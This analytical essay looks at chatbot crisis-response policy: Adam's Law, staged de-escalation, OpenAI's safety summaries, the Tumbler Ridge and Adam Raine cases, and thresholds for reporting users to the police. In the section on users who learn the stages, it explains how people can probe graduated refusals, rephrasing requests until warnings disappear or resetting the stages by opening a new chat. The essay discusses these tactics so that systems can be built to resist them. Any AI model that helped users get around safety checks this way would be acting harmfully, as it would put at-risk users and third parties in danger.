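When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child direct access to a crisis line, or do both. The operator must tell the child if it notifies the parent, and it may not choose that option if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Once an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's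 *A Victory for Children* and Lecher both describe the law more broadly, as requiring operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

This choice makes sense for a teenager whose parents are part of the danger. But it also lets a company meet the requirement with a helpline button every time, even when a parent is nearby and would want to know. Nothing published shows which option keeps children safe more often.

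Ending the conversation is usually the wrong response to suicide risk. Under Anthropic's rules for Claude, the model responds to persistent abuse by redirecting, redirecting again and then ending the chat, but it does not follow this sequence when there are signs that the user may be about to harm themselves or someone else.

As the chatbot becomes firmer with Nora, it should involve more people. It might start with a question, then move to a helpline and then to a trusted contact, while it keeps talking to her. But it can end the chat with a user who demands graphic abuse for the twentieth time, because doing so doesn't deprive that user of help.

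### The Compassionate Completion Standard

Ni and Yang's Compassionate Completion Standard is the most detailed published plan for a gradual refusal. They adapted it from methods therapists use to repair a damaged relationship and to help clients work through mixed feelings about change. It begins before any danger arises, when the chatbot explains that it is an AI and that it will tell the user if a safety rule applies.

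Suppose the chatbot told Nora this in her first week. In her fifth week, she asks it to help with a goodbye letter for her brother to find. The chatbot flags the request internally but keeps the chat open, which is the "soft hold" stage. It answers, "I can tell this matters, so let's slow down for a minute." It then acknowledges how she feels, saying, "You've lost a lot this month. I can see why you're worn out." When Nora asks whether it will write the letter, it explains the limit, saying, "I won't help with a goodbye letter. That's a rule I work under. How is that to hear?"

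Nora replies that she knew the chatbot would say that. It offers her a choice of calling a helpline, writing to her brother now, or talking about what makes either step hard. She chooses to write to her brother. The chatbot keeps a steady tone and says the limit comes from its design, not from anything she did wrong. They draft two lines asking him to ring tonight, and the chatbot asks whether the plan feels manageable and what she will do if he doesn't answer. It then sums up what she has decided and tells her she can come back.

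This is much kinder than closing the chat and giving Nora a phone number. But the chatbot never asks whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight, and none of Ni and Yang's sample lines includes that question. A crisis worker would probably ask it before discussing any letter. The checklist also gives no condition for going straight to emergency help, so a system that followed it literally would take the same slow, gentle approach with everyone.

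In one sample line for the closing stage, the chatbot tells the user that "we can keep building on what's working for you" when they return. This makes the ending feel less final, but it also presents the chatbot as the user's support, as the models that stopped making referrals soonest tended to do. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them emotionally, so a service for teenagers would probably need a different ending.

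Ni and Yang proposed the standard without a trial. They describe it as a design hypothesis and ask for randomized trials to test and refine the stages. It would also be useful to test removing stages, because a version that only explained the limit, asked about danger and offered a choice might do nearly as much good in a third of the time.

### When to skip stages

One objection to staged de-escalation is that it wastes time in an emergency. If a system had to work through five stages and the user took two minutes to answer each message, ten minutes would pass before the firmest step. That delay could be fatal for someone who has already hurt themselves.

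A staged system doesn't have to start at the first stage. Whether to include a stage depends partly on whether its result could change what the system does next. At a 10% chance of danger, the check-in question was worth asking because the answer could move the estimate to 74% or 5%. Suppose Nora's first alarming message puts the estimate at 90%. With the same invented numbers, a denial would lower it only to 82%. The system should offer crisis help whatever she answers, so it shouldn't wait for her answer. In the same message, it can ask where she is and whether anyone is with her.

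By this test, a system should skip the mild stages in several situations:

- The user describes a plan and means to act on it soon.
- The user has already been hurt or has hurt someone.
- The user threatens a particular person and seems able to carry out the threat.
- A mild step would make things worse, as when a man who believes that the chatbot is sending him secret messages gets a warm question from it about his mission.

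A chatbot can skip stages without being cold. Ni and Yang accept that a clinician who takes restrictive action in a crisis isn't abandoning the client, as long as they are open about it and maintain the relationship. Similarly, a chatbot can give an emergency number in its first sentence and continue the conversation.

Firm steps also differ in how easily the company can undo them. If the user turns out to be a novelist, an emergency number and a direct question have only taken up a few seconds of her time, but a message to her mother is hard to undo. The system can therefore skip quickly to steps that are easy to reverse and require more certainty before taking one that isn't. OpenAI's reviewers aim to assess trusted contact cases in under an hour, which is still slow for an emergency, so the chatbot has to offer immediate help during the review.

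### Users who learn the stages

Graduated responses make it easier for a determined user to learn how the system works. A check-in, a partial answer or a change of model shows how close a request is to the line, while a hard stop shows only that the user has crossed it. Someone who wants dangerous information can use these signals to rephrase the request until the warnings disappear.

The best protection is to withhold the most dangerous material at every stage. If the chatbot won't give a furious man his colleague's address at any stage, he can't get it by returning to the mildest one. Separate thresholds for moving up and down also help, because one polite message then won't cancel out ten threatening ones.

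People in distress may learn the stages for a different reason. If Nora knows that a mention of suicide could lead to a message to her brother, she may stop mentioning it. Keeping the stages secret would work only until the first notice went out, and she would then have a better reason to distrust the chatbot. Adam's Law rules out secrecy for children with linked accounts, since operators must tell them that a parent may hear about signs of danger. Some teenagers will say less as a result, but others may say more if they want an adult to find out without having to start the conversation themselves.

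Nora can also easily get around the stages by opening a new chat. Unless the system carries over information from the old one, it will start again with the mildest step.

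## Warning signs across conversations, account bans and reports to the police

A new chat resets the stages and also hides the evidence from earlier chats. Suppose a man who is furious with a colleague asks a chatbot on Monday to help him complain about her. On Thursday, in another chat, he asks which evenings her office stays open late. The following week, in a third, he asks how to leave his savings to his sister. Taken one at a time, these are a workplace grievance, a question about opening hours and estate planning. Only someone who reads all three has much reason to worry about the colleague.

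A system that reviews the whole account can use what the man said on Monday to interpret what he asks on Thursday. It can also detect patterns that no single chat shows, such as a rise from one alarming message a month to one a day. If the company has banned him before, linking accounts can reveal that he has come back under a different email address. A human reviewer can then look for an ordinary explanation, such as a job that involves locking up the building.

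But several people may share one account. A family may use the same login for a teenager's homework, a father's divorce and a grandmother's questions about dying, and a system that combines these conversations could wrongly detect a crisis. Linking accounts can make this worse if the system treats two people who share a laptop as one person.

### What OpenAI's safety summaries record

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 give ChatGPT a narrow memory of this kind. OpenAI says the summaries aren't meant for personalization or general long-term memory. A useful note about Nora might record that she had given away a valued possession and written a farewell to her brother, but not that she dislikes her job. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

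OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but hasn't said how long that is. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it. If a summary lasted two weeks, a note about the guitar could expire before Nora mentioned the cat. If it lasted a year, ChatGPT might still respond to her with extra caution long after she had recovered. One compromise would be to let notes about slight dangers expire sooner and renew them if new signs appeared.

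A summary helps only if one model recognizes that a conversation is worth recording and ChatGPT later recognizes that the record matters. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the other, both would work only 64% of the time.

The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible additions, but not delusion. Allan Brooks did not threaten to harm himself or anyone else, so he would probably not have had a summary.

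### How much the summaries helped

OpenAI tested the May 2026 updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The gains it reported differ by type of risk:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

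Only the second row tests whether context carries over from one chat to another. Within a single conversation, the model can usually read the earlier messages, so the gains in the other rows probably come from better training. It's unclear how much the summaries contributed to the result in the second row, because OpenAI also trained the model to use such context more carefully.

The missing starting rates make these percentages hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that a model's safe responses rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves seven failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. Readers also can't rank the rows without the starting rates, because a 16% increase from 80% would remove nearly two-thirds of the failures, while a 50% increase from 20% would remove only an eighth.

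The percentages do limit how well the earlier version can have performed. No model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, so a relative gain of 50% means the starting rate was at most 67%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of the time in the long suicide and self-harm conversations. By the same reasoning, it failed at least 28% of the time when signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several chats, and at least 34% of the time when signs of violence were. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ordinary failure rates were presumably lower. The company has published before-and-after scores for other tests, and doing so here would have answered most of these questions.

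OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, which would be reassuring if a 4 means a small error. But if the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that about one summary in six was worthless and the rest were perfect. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, though we can't confirm that from the average alone.

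Mistakes in a summary can be more harmful than mistakes in a reply. If ChatGPT misunderstands Nora during a chat, she can correct it right there. But if a summary wrongly records the suicidal plan of a character in her novel as her own, she may notice only that ChatGPT is oddly cautious in her next chat. OpenAI's post doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct their summaries.

### Tumbler Ridge

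Safety summaries change what ChatGPT says to the user. OpenAI decides separately whether to act against the account or tell anyone else about it. The best-documented example of such a decision concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's part in the case (O'Leary, 2026).

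OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account by June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account that month but didn't refer it to the police because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

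The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts, and some thought they were warning signs, but management decided against contacting the police.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for finding banned users who return had missed this user. O'Leary's letter gives neither the date the user opened the second account nor what they wrote there, so it is unclear whether finding it sooner would have revealed a plan.

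Victims have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew the attacker was planning the shooting and consciously chose not to warn the authorities, according to Mother Jones (2026). They also say it knew about earlier violent attacks and did nothing about the risk. OpenAI has said that after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it found an account believed to belong to the suspect and gave the information to the police. It also faces a criminal investigation in Florida and denies wrongdoing.

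The lawsuits and the letter disagree about what the June 2025 chats showed. Descriptions of violence are evidence that someone may be dangerous, but they aren't necessarily a plan. If the chats contained a plan, OpenAI misjudged them under its own rules. If they contained only violent scenarios, the company may have applied its rules correctly, and the rules set too high a bar for reporting someone to the police.

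OpenAI has since made its reporting criteria more flexible because, O'Leary wrote, a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack even when violence is imminent. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. This is a significant admission, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case in hindsight. It is harder to estimate how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria and how many of those users would never hurt anyone, and the letter gives no figures for either.

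O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in the letter. It would have taken much less work than searching every account again, because reviewers had already read these chats and found something seriously wrong.

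### Flagging, banning and reporting

The Tumbler Ridge account crossed two of OpenAI's thresholds and, in the company's judgment, fell short of another. These thresholds are easy to picture as marks on a single scale of danger, but they answer different questions:

| Decision | The question | What OpenAI looks for | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Is this worth a person's time? | An automated signal of possible harm | OpenAI's reviewers |
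| Ban | Has this user broken the rules? | A "bannable offense", judged in context | The user |
| Report | Is this user about to hurt someone? | An imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

Reviewers can be nearly certain about banning someone and still be very unsure about reporting them to the police. A ban concerns what the person has already done, which reviewers can often establish from the chats, but a report requires a prediction about what the person will do offline. A teenager who makes threats to shock the chatbot may clearly break the rules without being dangerous, while the man with the furious complaint might be dangerous even though he has broken no rule.

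OpenAI says that, between the two decisions, cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more detailed investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Only a limited subset of flagged cases reaches this stage.

For child sexual abuse material, banning and reporting have the same threshold. OpenAI says it bans any user who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. This works because the attempt is itself the offense, so nobody has to predict what the user will do. If the same rule applied to violent language, many of the people reported to the police would only be angry or writing crime fiction.

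### What a ban achieves when nobody else knows

According to OpenAI, most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. Such a ban stops ChatGPT from helping with an attack, which might prevent the attack if it depended on that help. It also makes clear to the user that their behavior was unacceptable.

If the violence doesn't depend on the chatbot, a banned user still has the same grievance and the same access to the intended victim. They can switch to a chatbot from another company, which won't know about the ban, or try to return to this one. OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones, but the second Tumbler Ridge account shows that this can fail. In the earlier decision rule, the share of harm that a ban prevents may therefore be close to zero in these cases.

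A ban also means that OpenAI can see what the user writes only if it finds the person's next account, so it could miss the violent scenarios turning into a plan with a named target and a date. If it bans the user without reporting them, it may be the only organization that knows about the danger, even though it has stopped receiving information about it.

If the company left the account open, it would be serving someone it considers potentially violent, perhaps for months, while staff read that person's private messages. If staff missed the crucial message, the company would struggle to explain why it had let the person keep using the service.

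The Tumbler Ridge case shows another problem with the word "imminent". The shooting happened about eight months after the ban. The user may have been dangerous in June 2025 even if no attack was imminent. A company that reports only imminent threats will miss such a person if it assesses them only once, on the day it bans them. It could schedule another assessment after a month, search again for new accounts and record why it decided against a report. None of this would require reporting everyone it bans to the police.

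Some bans will be mistaken, and OpenAI lets users appeal. An appeal can restore the account and chat history of a novelist whose threats were dialogue for a book. It may also give the company some of the context that reviewers lacked, whether the user calmly explains the messages or replies with a threat.

### Adam Raine

Reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge chats and decided against a report. The dispute over Adam Raine's death is about flags that, his family says, led to no effective action. Adam, a 16-year-old from southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. PolitiFact, using transcripts from his family, describes how he went from asking about geometry and chemistry to confiding in the chatbot. "You're my only friend, to be honest," he wrote in March. He said his brother was friends only with what Adam showed him. Adam died by suicide in 2025, and his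 parents sued OpenAI.

In their complaint, the family allege that OpenAI's moderation system was tracking Adam's chats in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. The family also count 213 mentions of suicide in his own messages. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week, but the family say the system never stopped the conversations.

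If these figures are right, the chats were almost certainly about self-harm. A single message can score above 90% because of a song lyric or an essay question, but 23 such messages over several months are unlikely to all be mistakes. The scores measured whether a message contained self-harm content, not how much danger Adam was in.

Weekly flags rose to more than 20, over six times the December rate, and only an account-level system can use this kind of evidence. Part of the increase could reflect heavier use, since someone who sends more messages will usually set off more flags. The total number of messages he sent each week would show how much. But heavier use would not have been reassuring either, because the teenager was telling the chatbot that it was his only friend.

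Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching chats for self-harm or psychological distress. This may explain why detection led to so little, since a classifier can score a message without anyone being responsible for acting on the score. Adler found much the same gap when he ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's chats.

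OpenAI disputes the family's account. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint included selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context. OpenAI had supplied that context in its response, along with what it called difficult facts about his mental health and life circumstances. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In an update on December 17, 2025, OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision about what to make public. The main allegations were still unresolved at that point.

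More context could change how the chats look. Techdirt notes that ChatGPT at first tried to reassure Adam when he expressed suicidal thoughts, so the conversation wasn't uniformly harmful. But those replies don't explain why nobody reviewed the account if the system had flagged hundreds of messages about self-harm.

Ending the conversations without telling anyone would have taken away what Adam called his only friend and left his family no better informed. The chatbot needed to withhold dangerous information throughout, and the most useful further step would probably have been to involve someone who could sit with him. OpenAI didn't introduce parental controls, which can alert a parent to signs of acute distress, until the fall of 2025.

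### When reviewers fall behind

A human usually reviews the case before an alert goes to a parent or a report goes to the police. According to the Pulitzer Center, Sarah, a member of OpenAI's overstretched review team, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Small increases in workload can cause long delays in a group like this. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of 100 flags an hour, and that flags arrive at random and vary in how long they take. In a standard queueing model, the average time from flag to decision is 1 / (*c* − *a*) hours, where *c* is the number of flags the team can handle in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive. With 90 flags an hour, the average is six minutes. With 99 flags, only 10% more, it is an hour.

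If more than 100 flags arrive an hour, the team never catches up. At 110 an hour, the backlog grows by 240 flags a day. After a month it reaches 7,200, and a new flag waits three days for someone to read it. Lowering the flagging threshold slightly could cause this unintentionally, and the people who set the threshold might see better detection figures while the most urgent cases waited longer.

The team can read the highest-scoring cases first, which helps with explicit threats, but people whose risk the classifier underestimates then wait longest. Nora's question about the cat could stay near the back of the queue indefinitely, because newer messages with higher scores would keep going ahead of it. The team could move cases up as they get older. It could also reserve some reviewers for accounts where the pattern has worsened, even if no single message scores highly.

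People outside the company can also add to the queue. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists reports from users and others alongside automated detection, and says that OpenAI aims to review them as quickly as possible, but gives no specific timeframe. A worried friend may know something that doesn't appear in any chat, so a friend's report deserves high priority, although an angry former partner could abuse the same form.

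Adding reviewers would help most in cases like Adam's, if his family is right that the flags on his messages led to nothing. It wouldn't necessarily have changed the Tumbler Ridge decision, because about a dozen employees had already discussed the posts, and the decision depended on what the company required before it would call the police.

### Should companies report more users to the police?

OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a man in the state of Espírito Santo used ChatGPT to discuss plans to harm his eight-year-old son and himself. The system flagged the conversations as high risk, OpenAI alerted the authorities, and police arrested him. This is about as clear a case for reporting as there could be, since a child can't protect himself from a parent who has revealed his plans only to a chatbot. No one can be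 certain that the man would have acted, but few people would have wanted OpenAI to wait.

The man was also in danger of harming himself. In 2025, OpenAI said that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so it was the threat to the boy that made this case reportable. In such mixed cases, the danger to another person should determine whether to report, and the report should tell the police that the suspect may be suicidal.

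The earlier decision rule shows why some people want a lower threshold, since an action needs less certainty when it could prevent more harm. Suppose a wrongful police visit does 400 units of harm, a mass shooting does 10,000, and a report would prevent half the shooting's harm. Reporting is then justified when the probability of a shooting is above 400 / (400 + 5,000), or about 7%. The numbers are invented, but for grave enough violence the threshold will be well below 50%, so an attack shouldn't have to be more likely than not for a threat to count as "credible".

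Opponents worry about the mistaken reports that the same figure implies. If the company reported people whose probability of attacking was 7%, about 13 of every 14 would never have attacked anyone. The case for a low threshold depends on how badly a mistaken report hurts those 13 people, and on whether it hurts anyone else.

**Privacy.** Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Techdirt argues that lawsuits and demands for accountability over chatbot harms push companies to scan chats and report people. Companies do have an incentive to report, because they may be sued over an attack they didn't report, while someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may never learn why.

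Supporters can reply that OpenAI already scans chats and reads the flagged ones, so it wouldn't necessarily read more of them if it lowered its reporting threshold. But it would share more private conversations outside the company, and a user can't undo that by winning an appeal. Adam's case is also a weak argument for such a policy, because the danger was to himself and OpenAI said it would not report self-harm to the police.

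**Wrongful police contact.** Officers who arrive expecting a violent suspect may frighten or injure someone who is writing a thriller. The woman with a disability in Tang and colleagues' interviews was afraid that calling a crisis line would bring the police to her home. Several people may also share an account, so the police could question the wrong member of a household.

Better reports could reduce these risks. A company can tell the police how uncertain it is, which innocent explanations its reviewers considered and whether the person seems to be in crisis. OpenAI promised Canada a direct point of contact with law enforcement, which should get the information to the right officers sooner but can't ensure that they respond gently.

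People may hide violent thoughts from a chatbot for the same reason that they may hide distress. Someone frightened by such thoughts could then lose the only conversation in which anyone urged them to get help. A would-be attacker who stops talking to a chatbot also loses any help it gave with the plan, but that doesn't help people who wanted the chatbot to talk them out of violence.

How these effects balance depends on numbers that nobody seems to have measured. Suppose that, among 100 dangerous users, a lower threshold leads to five more reports, and half of those prevent an attack, for an average of 2.5 attacks prevented. If the policy also makes 20 of the 100 stop confiding, and a good conversation would have calmed one in ten of those, it loses the chance to prevent two attacks. A small change in either estimate would reverse the result. Researchers could improve these estimates a little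 by asking people who have had violent thoughts what they would still tell a chatbot under different reporting rules, though people may not predict their own behavior well.

The 2026 legislation described earlier mostly doesn't set a standard for when to call the police. Adam's Law directs warnings about children's self-harm to parents or crisis services. California's AB 1988 covers threats to others, but as introduced it would send repeated threats to a human moderator, who would still need some standard for calling the police. OpenAI's promises to Canada, which include further work on its referral criteria, are in a letter, not a statute.

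O'Leary's letter also commits OpenAI to working on transparency about its reports to the police. The number of reports alone would be a poor measure, because a company could raise it by reporting weaker cases. It would be more useful to know how many reports led police to a real threat and how many concerned people who had no intention of hurting anyone. OpenAI can't produce those figures unless the police tell it what they found.
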